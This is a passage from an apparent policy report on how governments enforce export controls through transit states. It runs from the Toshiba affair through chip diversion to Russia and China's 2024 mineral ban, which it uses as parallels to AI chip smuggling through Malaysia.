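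Japan gave way quickly once it took the matter seriously. The Los Angeles Times' *The Toshiba Affair* (1987) quotes Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone calling the sale "a grave act of treachery" against the Japanese people as well as America, hours before his trade minister left for Washington. MITI had already imposed a one-year ban on Toshiba Machine's exports to CoCom's forbidden destinations, though it later lifted the ban for China, which the West then treated more leniently than the Soviet bloc. The parent company's chairman and president both resigned.

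By September Japan had changed its law. The White House (1987) welcomed the longer sentences, longer time limits for prosecution and stricter licensing, as well as a law that Norway was about to introduce. In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives (*The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others*, 1988). It fined the company two million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and neither executive went to prison. Congress settled that year for three-year bans on government purchases from Toshiba and on imports from Toshiba Machine, far less than a complete import ban.

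Accounts differ on how much Japan changed. A National Academies study found that Tokyo was running a far more rigorous system nearly three years later. According to a Christian Science Monitor article written closer to the events, MITI had kept its authority over licences and left the foreign ministry and the defence agency a minor role.

Japan had several reasons to comply that Britain and France had lacked in 1982. Toshiba Machine had broken Japanese law as well as CoCom's rules, so Japan could punish it without accepting American jurisdiction. Japan also sold far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The falsified papers were easy to prove, but the damage was harder to establish. *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after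 the sale. The Soviet Union already had the machines, and the dispute stayed among the allies.

### Customs officers around Yugoslavia, 1992–96

When Yugoslavia broke up, the United Nations Security Council banned arms sales to all its territory. In May 1992 it also imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) for its part in the war in Bosnia. The country had long land borders, and the Danube, a major international river, ran through it, so the embargo depended on neighbours that were mostly poor, had only recently left communism and did much of their trade with or through Serbia.

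Western governments offered them Sanctions Assistance Missions, teams of foreign customs officers who worked at the border alongside local officials. According to UIA's *Sanction Assistance Missions (SAMs)*, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, later the OSCE, set up the first missions in Hungary, Romania and Macedonia in September 1992, and Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia and Ukraine followed in 1993. The foreign officers advised, and the host government kept the legal power to stop a shipment. If a lorry driver's papers looked doubtful, the mission could send them to a communications centre in Brussels, whose staff checked with the customs service of the country that had supposedly issued them.

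The neighbours had agreed to the missions, but the embargo still cost them money. Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers special economic problems because of Security Council measures has the right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to compensation. The United Nations lists eight states that asked for help on these grounds: Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Macedonia, Ukraine and Uganda. Bulgaria and Romania claimed losses in the billions of dollars. They had an incentive to overestimate, but the losses were real, since exporters had to send their goods the long way round Serbia. The UN mostly responded by appealing to lenders and donors.

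Macedonia was the hardest case. It is landlocked, and its main routes ran north through Serbia and south to the Greek port of Thessaloniki. In February 1994 Greece closed the southern route in a dispute over Macedonia's name, and kept it closed for about a year and a half. Macedonia could hardly close the northern route as well, and much trade continued across the Serbian border. It had very few alternatives, though the UN's critics could fairly call this sanctions busting.

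Yugoslavia, the target of the embargo, did retaliate against a transit state in early 1993. Its vessels were still bringing fuel up the Danube past Romania and Bulgaria. When Romania began to enforce the embargo on the river, Yugoslavia detained Romanian vessels, and the Security Council objected in February. Detaining another country's ships is at step 4 of the response scale, seizure of property, although Belgrade could reply that other states were already stopping its own ships. The incident led to no fighting, and Romania did not leave the embargo. The Western European Union, a defence organisation, soon sent police and customs officers with patrol boats to help on the Danube.

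Concessions from Belgrade also followed stricter enforcement. In April 1993 the Security Council tightened the embargo, and within days the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, was pressing the Bosnian Serbs to accept a peace plan, which they rejected. In August 1994 he announced that he was closing the border with them, and the Council rewarded him by suspending some minor sanctions. The Council suspended the trade embargo in November 1995, when the parties reached a peace agreement at Dayton, and ended it the following October. The United Nations' *Yugoslav Sanctions Committee Submits Final Report to Security Council and Is Dissolved* (1996) records the end of the committee that had run the embargo. The border checks plainly did not widen the war, but how much they contributed to the peace agreement is uncertain, because NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb positions and Croatia had won back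 most of its territory in the months before Dayton.

Stremlau (1996), in *Sharpening International Sanctions*, argued for a stronger UN role in sanctions generally. The Yugoslav example partly supports that view and is consistent with Drezner's finding about coalitions backed by an international organisation.

### Dubai and the unused country group, 2007

By 2006 American officials, already concerned about Dubai's role in evading sanctions on Iran, were also worried about electronics that had passed through its traders and ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first acted against the traders, issuing an order in June 2006 that required a licence for exports to a Dubai company and others connected with it. Its *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2007) added nine more names a year later.

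In February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked for comments on a much broader measure, a new category of countries called "Destinations of Diversion Concern" (*Country Group C*, 2007). BIS would judge a country by factors such as its volume of transshipment, the strength of its export controls and its willingness to cooperate. It named no countries and said only that licensing policy would "likely change" for those on the list. Export Law Blog considered "likely" coy, since there would be no other reason to have a list (*Coming Soon*, 2007).

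The Emirates were widely expected to be the main candidate for Group C. The Export Law Blog quotes a press report that Christopher Padilla, the assistant secretary for export administration, soon told American officials that the country would not be on the list. The decision followed talks in Washington with the Emirati economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, and the Emirati cabinet's approval of a draft export-control law, which the Emirates enacted that August. BIS never placed a country in Group C, and the heading in its regulations is still empty.

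This looks like a successful threat of the hidden kind that Drezner described. Washington let the Emirates know that a step 3 measure was possible, and the Emirates offered a law before Washington had to impose the measure. Iran, the target, had nothing specific to retaliate against.

The threat was probably one of several causes. Since 2004 a Security Council resolution had required every state to have export controls on materials for weapons of mass destruction, and the Emirates had done little to comply. They also had other reasons to protect their relations with Washington. The year before, an outcry in Congress had led the state-owned company DP World to sell the American ports it had just bought, and an official label as a diversion risk would have revived that dispute.

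Passing a law is also much easier than enforcing it. In the Congressional Record (2008), a senator still named the Emirates, along with Britain, as a route by which technology had reached Iran. Early's account of Dubai shows that curbing the trade took years. The U.S. threat therefore produced a legal framework without a quarrel, but the route stayed open for some years.

### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians, 2018–21

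On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou as she changed planes in Vancouver. She was the chief financial officer of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and the daughter of its founder. The United States had requested the arrest under its extradition treaty with Canada. The US Justice Department's *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* (2021) describes charges of bank fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that Meng had misled a bank about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, and so put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions.

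Nine days later China detained two Canadians: Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat who worked for a research organisation, and Michael Spavor, a businessman who arranged trips to North Korea. China accused them of endangering its security. In January a Chinese court increased a third Canadian's sentence for drug smuggling, that of Robert Schellenberg, from 15 years in prison to death. In March China stopped buying canola seed from two large Canadian exporters, and from June to November it suspended all imports of Canadian meat. Beijing gave a separate reason for each step, such as pests in the seed.

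Canada kept Meng under house arrest while its courts considered the American extradition request. In 2020 a group of former Canadian politicians and diplomats urged Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to let her go, which the justice minister had the power to do. Trudeau refused, saying that giving in would put other Canadians abroad at risk. CTV News' *Canada condemns China after court sentences Michael Spavor to 11 years* reports that the verdict on Spavor came in August 2021, after a closed trial. Meng's extradition hearings in Vancouver were then in their last days.

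American prosecutors resolved the case on 24 September 2021 through an agreement in which Meng admitted misleading the bank, and she flew home. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Kovrig and Spavor left Chinese airspace at about the same time. CTV News' *Two Canadians in prisoner swap freed for health reasons* reports China's explanation that they were released on bail for medical reasons. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on passing of 1,000 days since Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor* (2021) had called the detentions arbitrary, and the timing of both the arrests and the releases makes that much easier to believe than a coincidence. Hong Kong Free Press' *US drops charges against Huawei exec Meng Wanzhou* (2022) reports that the Justice Department dropped the charges against Meng in December 2022.

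Meng's arrest was at step 2 of the response scale and the detention of the two Canadians was at step 4. China therefore escalated against Canada, which had helped with the enforcement. It treated the United States very differently. On the evening of the arrest, Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump agreed a truce in their trade war over dinner in Buenos Aires, and the talks continued after the arrest and produced a deal in January 2020. Canada bought much less from China than the United States did and could do China far less harm in return, so China risked less by punishing Canada.

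Whom Canada arrested also mattered. Two months earlier, Belgium had extradited a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, to the United States, and China's public response was a protest. Meng was the heir to one of China's most prominent companies, and her arrest looked to many Chinese like an attack on Huawei. Trump encouraged this view by telling Reuters, ten days after the arrest, that he would intervene if it helped him get a trade deal. As the Trent affair also suggests, governments seem to mind losing prominent people more than losing goods. Arresting a Malaysian freight agent is unlikely to have the same effect, but the arrest in Kuala Lumpur of a senior executive at a large Chinese AI company might.

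### How the sender treated the government in between

| Case | Treatment by the sender | Reply of the ally or transit state | Reply of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Consulted, then overruled; penalties on its firms | Open defiance | None needed |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | Threatened by Congress | Prosecution and stricter law | None of note |
| Yugoslavia | Consulted; help with customs but little compensation | Mostly complied, with leaks | Detained Romanian vessels; later made concessions |
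| United Arab Emirates | Threatened, then spared | New law, weak enforcement at first | None needed |
| Huawei | Asked under a treaty; no compensation | Complied | Detained Canadians; restricted trade |

Consultation did not guarantee cooperation. American officials talked to the allies about Soviet trade for months before June 1982, then imposed the measure the allies had refused. Threats worked on Japan and the Emirates, whose governments could satisfy Washington by passing laws of their own. In the pipeline dispute, allied governments could satisfy Washington only by making companies break contracts. The Malaysian government could meet a demand for permits on imported chips with its own law, but a request to shut data centres that already have Chinese customers would be closer to the pipeline demand.

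The pipeline case is the only one in which the government imposing controls bypassed the other government outright, by sending orders straight to companies in Europe. BIS does much the same when it tells a Malaysian-owned data centre what it may do with American chips. Britain and France could risk blocking such orders because Washington needed them as allies and because other firms could make the equipment. Washington needs Malaysia less, and Malaysia has almost no alternative source of advanced chips, so it is more likely to protest than to order its companies to disobey.

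Whether the other government already accepted the rule seems to have mattered more than how the sender approached it. Japan had accepted CoCom's list, the Security Council's embargo bound Yugoslavia's neighbours, at least formally, and Canada had an extradition treaty with the United States. By contrast, the British and French governments had never agreed that the pipeline should be stopped. CoCom closed in 1994, and neither Malaysia nor Singapore belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that replaced it, so the United States has no shared rule to invoke when it makes requests of them about AI chips.

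Nobody properly compensated governments for helping. That left Canada and Romania open to pressure from the target, which makes cooperation less attractive to transit states. Since 2018, a government considering whether to arrest a prominent Chinese citizen for Washington has had a recent example of the possible consequences. In February 2021 Canada and more than fifty other countries signed a declaration against detaining foreigners as a bargaining tool. The signatories promised solidarity but did not commit to imposing penalties.

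Five well-known cases cannot show whether the way a government was treated caused its response. Governments that impose controls tend to consult those that already agree with them, so consultation may reflect agreement more than produce it. The allies' behaviour after the pipeline dispute is some evidence that the approach matters. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the United States was making progress in strengthening CoCom's list in 1983, only months after the allies had defied it over the pipeline. Many observers attributed this progress to documented cases in which American officials could show that a particular Western technology had gone into Soviet weapons.

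## Chips for Russia through third countries since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union (EU) and their partners restricted exports of many goods to Russia, including chips. Chips kept arriving through Hong Kong, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia, and in 2023 Western governments began to act against those routes. This case is the closest parallel to the dispute over AI chips, although here Russia is the target state and China is both a transit state and a supplier.

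Russian missiles and drones mostly use ordinary, mass-produced chips, so Western governments could not concentrate on a few expensive machines. The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain instead drew up the Common High Priority List, a set of customs codes for the goods Russia is most likely to divert, as *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* explains. The list covers 50 types of product, from microelectronics to precision machine tools, according to *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026). Banks and exporters can check orders against the codes without technical knowledge of missiles.

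### Tracing goods that change direction

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, searched monthly export records from January 2017 to December 2023 for signs of rerouting. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks. Exports from the EU and Britain to all three rose sharply after the invasion. The rise alone is weak evidence of rerouting, since demand in those countries might have grown for other reasons.

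They therefore combined three comparisons: before with after the sanctions, sanctioned with other goods, and these three countries with the rest of the world. Suppose, in an invented example, that exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rise from 100 to 180 and exports of other goods from 100 to 140, while both rise equally elsewhere. A general rise in Armenian demand could explain the increase to 140, but not why exports of sanctioned goods ended about 29% higher than that. In the real data, the extra rise was between 25% and 45%, depending on the type of goods. It was absent before the war, began within weeks and took a few months to reach full size.

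The comparison probably understates rerouting because its baseline is goods that were not under sanctions. Dealers rerouted those goods too, since many Western companies had left Russia voluntarily.

Some dealers never needed a buyer in Central Asia. A lorry from Germany to Kyrgyzstan often crosses Russia, and its cargo could simply stay there. To find such cargoes, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov divided the imports that the three countries recorded from each European exporter by the exports that the exporter recorded to them. The ratio had been close to one for years. In 2022 it fell by more than 40 percentage points, and over $2 billion of goods a year went missing. For one category of engine parts it fell from 95% to 17%. (The check behind Epoch AI's Malaysian estimate uses the same two kinds of record, but there the goods appear in China's figures without having left Malaysia's.)

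About half of the suspicious trade with the three countries seems to have disappeared in this way. But in total, that trade replaced less than a tenth of the sanctioned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling to Russia directly, though the share exceeded half for more than 450 products, including laptops.

Larger flows went through bigger trading centres. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses records of individual shipments through Russian customs, about 12 million in 2022 alone. The records include trademarks, so the researchers could distinguish Western brands sold by Hong Kong dealers from Chinese brands. Direct sales of Western brands fell by around 70%. Dealers in neutral countries, mainly China, Türkiye, Hong Kong, the Emirates and Serbia, replaced roughly a fifth of the lost sales of industrial and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military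 uses). Switching to other brands replaced a further 23% of the lost sales for dual-use goods and 39% for industrial goods.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, matched the sanctions lists of 35 countries to Russian customs data. Imports of sanctioned varieties (products from a particular country, such as bearings from Germany) fell by 55% after the invasion. Total imports of those products from all countries fell by 27% through 2023, so other suppliers made up about half of the loss. Russian firms that had relied on the sanctioned varieties lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

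The two teams disagree about how Russia replaced the lost imports. Egorov and colleagues attribute the growth in trade with friendly countries almost entirely to rerouting and little of it to those countries' own factories, while the trademark study attributes most of the replacement to switching brands. The teams use different measures and comparison groups. On either account, dealers in third countries replaced some of the lost goods, but far from all.

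### Less supply at higher prices

The more recent *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026), from the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, shows a similar trend for goods on the high-priority list. Russian imports of these goods have fallen by more than half in value, although a country at war needs more of them. Direct sales from the countries imposing sanctions have almost stopped, and China accounts for about 75% of the trade that exporters report. The KSE Institute found little large-scale diversion through the customs union, and what there was often went through Kazakhstan. Hong Kong's share of Russia's imports of processors and other integrated circuits is rising, which may show how Western chips still reach Russia.

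However, the Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia's Wartime Trade* relays a report that flows of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025. Both findings can be true, because a few product lines may grow while the total shrinks.

Russia also pays more for dual-use goods from China. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) describes a study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports more of the institute's results.

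| Goods | Change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| EU and British goods sold to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan | About 3% above what the earlier trend implied | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Goods that those three countries sold to Russia | Up about 70% | Chupilkin and colleagues |
| Western brands entering Russia from outside the customs union | About 25% dearer, relative to other brands, by mid-2023 | Chupilkin and colleagues |
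| Chinese goods under Western export controls, 2021–24 | Up 87% for Russia, 9% for other buyers | The Moscow Times |
| Turkish exports of sanctioned goods | Up 25–55% compared with other exports | Ukrinform |

The first two rows suggest that the mark-up arises after the goods leave Europe, when middlemen handle them. Higher prices can also hide a fall in quantity. Ukrinform reports that Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the volume fell by 13%, so the average price doubled.

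The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much Russia still gets. The Finnish researchers found that prices of controlled goods had risen by 75% on average across 14 exporting countries. If prices rose as much for goods on the high-priority list, a 50% fall in value would mean a fall of about 70% in quantity (0.5 divided by 1.75 is 0.29 of the original quantity). However, the two sets of goods are not identical, and some of the average price increase may come from Russia buying better versions of the same product.

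Most of this loss came from the original controls. Russian imports of sanctioned goods collapsed in the spring of 2022, before anyone had done much about routes through third countries. Measuring the added effect of enforcement means looking at what changed when a particular route came under pressure.

### Closing the road across Russia

The clearest test began in February 2023, when the EU banned exporters from sending dual-use goods through Russia to other countries. The goods were already under sanctions, so the only new restriction was on the route. In June the EU extended the ban to industrial goods.

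Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that during 2023 the missing trade in dual-use goods shrank relative to trade in unsanctioned goods, while industrial and luxury goods showed no similar change. Extra exports of all sanctioned goods to the three countries also began to decline in March 2023, though they were still sizeable in December. The ban seems to have made one method of evasion riskier without ending it. Western officials were also threatening middlemen with penalties by then, which may account for some of the decline. Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, which are landlocked, also had to use longer routes for legitimate imports.

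### Blacklists and banks

The United States continued to list individual firms. In a rule that took effect on 1 November 2024, BIS added 46 entries to the Entity List, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Türkiye had 14, Russia 13 and China 11, and the other eight were in India, Malaysia and Singapore. Some of the firms had diverted American goods to Russia, while others had supplied listed Chinese companies or misled American inspectors. BIS designated 30 of them "Russian procurement entities", which extended the ban to many goods made abroad with American technology.

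Listing works best on companies that have other business to protect. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *To Comply or Not to Comply*, found in shipping records from large neutral countries that firms complied more if they sold more to the sanctioning countries, while purely domestic firms increased their sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. A dealer that serves only Russia can close and reopen under a new name. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes such shell companies as one of the channels that sustain Russia's war economy, and complains that new American designations have become rare.

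Banks are much harder to replace, and in December 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14114 let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that handled transactions for Russia's military industry. Mallory and Maberry (2023), in *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide*, quote Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen promising "decisive" and "surgical" action. The threat works because few international banks can manage without dollars. As Kenyon explains in *Secondary Sanctions*, Washington cannot tell a foreign bank what to do at home in its own currency, but it can forbid Americans to deal with that bank.

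European governments had already learned how little they could do to protect trade that the United States opposed. After the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, European companies left Iran even though the EU still supported the agreement, and a payment system that the EU set up for them failed (KSE, 2025). In 1982 Britain could order a turbine maker to honour its Soviet contract, but it could not have ordered an American bank to accept the payment.

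Chinese banks reacted within weeks. In February 2024 Russian newspapers reported that Zhejiang Chouzhou Commercial Bank, which many Russian importers used, had stopped handling their payments, and larger Chinese banks delayed or refused transfers. China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, the first such fall since mid-2022. This happened without Washington sanctioning any large Chinese bank. Turkish banks also became more cautious, and Türkiye's exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first quarter.

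In China the effect did not last. Importers turned to smaller banks and paid agents to pass the money through other countries, and Chinese exports to Russia rose by about 4% in 2024 as a whole. The threat probably affected prices more than volumes, since each extra agent takes a commission. The Finnish researchers' 87% is far more than the 10–15% that Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found for some Chinese goods up to 2023. The studies use different methods, but a riskier payment system after 2023 would also help explain the difference.

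### The EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

In June 2023 the EU gave itself a stronger power, an "anti-circumvention tool" that allows it to ban exports of particular sanctioned goods to an entire third country. The European Commission called the tool a last resort, and the EU did not use it for almost three years.

Kyrgyzstan became the first case under the EU's anti-circumvention rules. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti-Circumvention Rules* describes a February 2026 draft covering metalworking machines and radio equipment. EU exports of these goods to Kyrgyzstan in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800% above their level before the invasion, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia were up by about 1,200%. The EU had held repeated talks with the Kyrgyz authorities and judged their controls ineffective. It did not have to prove that anyone had broken a rule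 on purpose, because the rules rely on trade data. Mondaq's *EU 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026) notes that the EU could apply the same analysis to other countries.

All 27 EU members had to agree. RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought Germany might object because it sells such machines. However, 24.KG's *Kyrgyzstan first targeted by EU anti-circumvention tool* attributes the delay to Hungary and Slovakia, which were blocking the whole package because Russian oil had stopped flowing through a pipeline across Ukraine. The Council adopted the package on 23 April 2026.

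Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) lists just two customs codes under the ban, one for machining centres and the other for communications equipment such as routers. Neither covers chips. A week later, two campaign groups asked the EU to extend the ban to every key high-priority item, according to Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026). The ban also applies to only one country, so a dealer can try ordering the same machine through Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan.

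The ban is a broad trade measure, step 3 on the response scale, and it followed years of step 2 action against Kyrgyz banks and firms. The EU therefore escalated because its milder tools had failed, not in response to any hostile act by Kyrgyzstan. Elsewhere it has kept to named firms. The April package added 28 firms and other bodies in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye, the Emirates and Thailand (KPMG, 2026). In July the EU listed two more companies in Kazakhstan, three in Kyrgyzstan and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*). The Council of the EU announced a smaller round in October in *Closing loopholes* (2026).

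By late November 2026 the EU had still not used the tool on chips, but the Commission had proposed another country-wide measure. According to BlackSeaNews (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the measure would stop European companies from dealing with cryptocurrency firms registered in Kyrgyzstan. The proposal also needs every member's vote.

### How the transit states replied

Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, told the United Nations in 2025 that Western restrictions amounted to interference in his country's internal affairs. As the EU's ban on selling CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan approached, the Financial Times reported that the country planned to sue the EU. Daniyar Amangeldiev, the first deputy head of the cabinet, then told The Insider (*EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*) that this was a misunderstanding and that the government was ready to act against firms supplying Russia.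 The Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* reports that he also worried about the "consequences for our image".

This was a mild reply from a country with a lot at stake. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov estimate that the additional Western trade through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan was worth between 8% and 11% of their national product in 2022. Including the extra goods from China and Türkiye, the Kyrgyz figure was as much as 90%. These figures measure the value of the goods, and middlemen keep only part of that, but their fees alone would matter to a small economy.

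Kazakhstan tried to satisfy both Russia and the countries imposing sanctions. In April 2023 it began tracking goods online as they entered and left the customs union, and that September President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Berlin that Kazakhstan would follow the sanctions. A few weeks later a deputy trade minister announced that Kazakhstan had banned the export of 106 products to Russia, but the ministry quickly denied it. Kazakhstan has good reason to avoid a quarrel with Russia, with which it shares a border of some 7,500 kilometres.

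Türkiye refused to join the sanctions, but in March 2023 it stopped sanctioned goods from crossing its territory on the way to Russia. The United Arab Emirates also stayed out, and American, British and European sanctions officials visited it repeatedly. The EU still adds firms in both countries to its sanctions lists, so their cooperation has been partial. Hong Kong's government says it applies only United Nations sanctions. None of these governments responded to action against its firms with trade measures.

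Political sympathy may explain some of the continuing trade. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) found that, relative to neutral countries, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely to export military goods to it after the invasion. Early's older evidence on sanctions busting pointed more to profit than to politics as the motive.

### China and the two Lithuanian banks

China was the only transit state that retaliated. In its eighteenth package of sanctions, in July 2025, the EU listed Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank for allegedly providing cryptocurrency services to Russia, according to WorldECR's *China sanctions Lithuanian banks in retaliation for 18th Sanctions Package measures* (2025). Both banks are in towns on the Russian border, where one would expect payments to go after the big banks withdrew. Within a week of the listing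 taking effect on 9 August, China's Ministry of Commerce put two Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas, on its countermeasures list and barred everyone in China from dealing with them, saying that the EU had harmed the lawful interests of Chinese companies.

On 23 April 2026 the EU removed the two Chinese banks from its list. Xinhua's *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions* (2026) reports that China lifted its countermeasures against the Lithuanian banks the next day and gave the EU's decision as its reason. The cause of a retaliation is usually hard to establish in this subject, but this one began and ended with the EU's listing of the banks. China lifted it even though the same EU package listed other Chinese firms.

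Each side acted against two banks, so China retaliated at step 2 without escalating. It also chose low-stakes targets. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2025) calls both banks small, and Urbo Bankas (2026) said that the measure had no material effect because its customers had sent little money to China. Both banks are in Lithuania, which had been on poor terms with Beijing since 2021, when it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name Taiwan. Beijing had only protested over most earlier listings of Chinese trading companies, so it may have retaliated this time because the listed companies were banks.

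China was a transit state in this case, defending its own firms, and did not need the goods. The case shows how China responds to enforcement against Chinese companies in a dispute between other countries. It could respond much more strongly to losing AI chips.

### Russia's replies and the limits of the parallel

Russia's harshest economic retaliation came before the serious campaign against third-country routes. In March 2022 it banned the export of more than 200 kinds of product, and by September it had stopped sending gas through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany. Both were step 3 measures, taken in response to the sanctions themselves and Western support for Ukraine.

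When enforcement reached the transit states, Moscow mostly looked for other ways to buy. In 2022 it had legalised "parallel imports", which enter without the trademark owner's permission. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) reports that these imports fell by nearly half in 2025, and cites tighter government controls and disruption at the borders. For payments, Russian businesses turned to the A7 network, which The Insider links to the exiled Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor, and to A7's rouble-pegged cryptocurrency, which a Kyrgyz company issues. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded to the EU's ban on machines for Kyrgyzstan with a protest (step 1), defending the re-exports as Kyrgyzstan pursuing its own national interests.

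Russia also did not visibly punish transit states for cooperating. In October 2024 it blocked several Kazakh farm products, citing pests, but Kazakhstan had banned Russian wheat two months earlier and had just declined to join the BRICS group of emerging economies. Either event explains the timing better than export controls do.

Russia's restrained response to enforcement against these routes is weak evidence of how China would respond. Russia was already fighting a major war and had used up many of its economic weapons against Europe in the first year, so it had little left to retaliate with when a dealer in Istanbul was blacklisted. China has used far fewer of its economic weapons, and it controls minerals that Western industry needs. The war also gave Russia a reason to pay almost any price for chips, which kept the routes profitable whatever the risk.

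The other large difference is in the substitutes available to each country. Russia could replace many Western parts with Chinese ones, at a cost, so closing a route rarely left it with nothing. Chinese companies that lose smuggled Nvidia chips can turn only to domestic chips, which are weaker and scarcer, or to whatever chips Washington licenses. Closing a route might therefore hurt China more than it hurt Russia, which would give China more reason to retaliate and smugglers more reason to find another route.

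The transit states are also in a different position. A government that helps to arm Russia risks being associated with the invasion of Ukraine, and some 45 jurisdictions had imposed their own sanctions on Russia. Malaysia faces no comparable embarrassment over a data centre with Chinese customers, and the pressure on it comes mainly from one country.

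## China's retaliation in December 2024 and October 2025

China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it has twice restricted them soon after a major American export-control measure. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. In October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, it claimed the right to require licenses for goods made anywhere in the world with Chinese rare earths. BIS had presented that rule as a way to stop evasion, including through subsidiaries in other countries. China's October response was far harsher than its December one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it minded enforcement much less than new controls.

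### A mineral ban within a day

The American package took effect on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment made abroad with American technology. A companion rule added about 140 names, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. The stated aim was to hinder what Chinese leaders call an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

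The package did include some enforcement. BIS gave exporters eight new warning signs of diversion and described the new listings partly as a way to reduce diversion. The equipment rule also covered factories in Malaysia and Singapore, although it exempted Japan and the Netherlands. But it covered Malaysia and Singapore because companies build equipment there, and the loss fell almost entirely on Chinese chipmakers.

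China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 3 December with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which took effect immediately. The ministry would "in principle" refuse to allow exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned exports of dual-use goods to the American military and promised stricter checks on graphite. Gallium goes into radar chips, germanium into night-vision lenses and antimony into ammunition. The superhard materials are mostly synthetic diamonds for cutting and grinding.

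MOFCOM cited national security and non-proliferation for the ban and did not mention the American package, but the timing leaves little doubt that the ban was retaliation. S&P Global's *China responds to US restrictions with export ban on select critical minerals* (2025) treats it as a reaction to the American measures, and VOA (2026) reports that many observers saw it as retaliation. China must have prepared the ban in advance. The press had been reporting the American plans for months, and China had required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for antimony since September 2024, so its officials only had to start refusing licences for exports to the United States.

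Both governments acted at step 3 of the response scale. Washington had required licences to export whole classes of goods to China, and China banned exports of whole classes of goods to the United States. China therefore matched the American step without escalating. A few days later, its market regulator also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, a step 2 action.

China also needed to prevent transshipment of its own goods. Notice 46 makes any person or organisation, in any country, legally liable for passing the banned Chinese goods on to Americans. According to Thomson Reuters, earlier Chinese export rules had no such broad ban on transshipment. The notice put a Thai trader reselling Chinese antimony to the United States in much the same legal position as a Malaysian dealer reselling servers with restricted American chips to China.

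Some exports also evaded China's ban. American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the following months, which suggests that Chinese material was being rerouted through those countries. Beijing seems to have responded mainly with a domestic campaign against mineral smuggling, announced in May 2025, rather than by penalizing the Thai or Mexican governments.

### What the 50% test does

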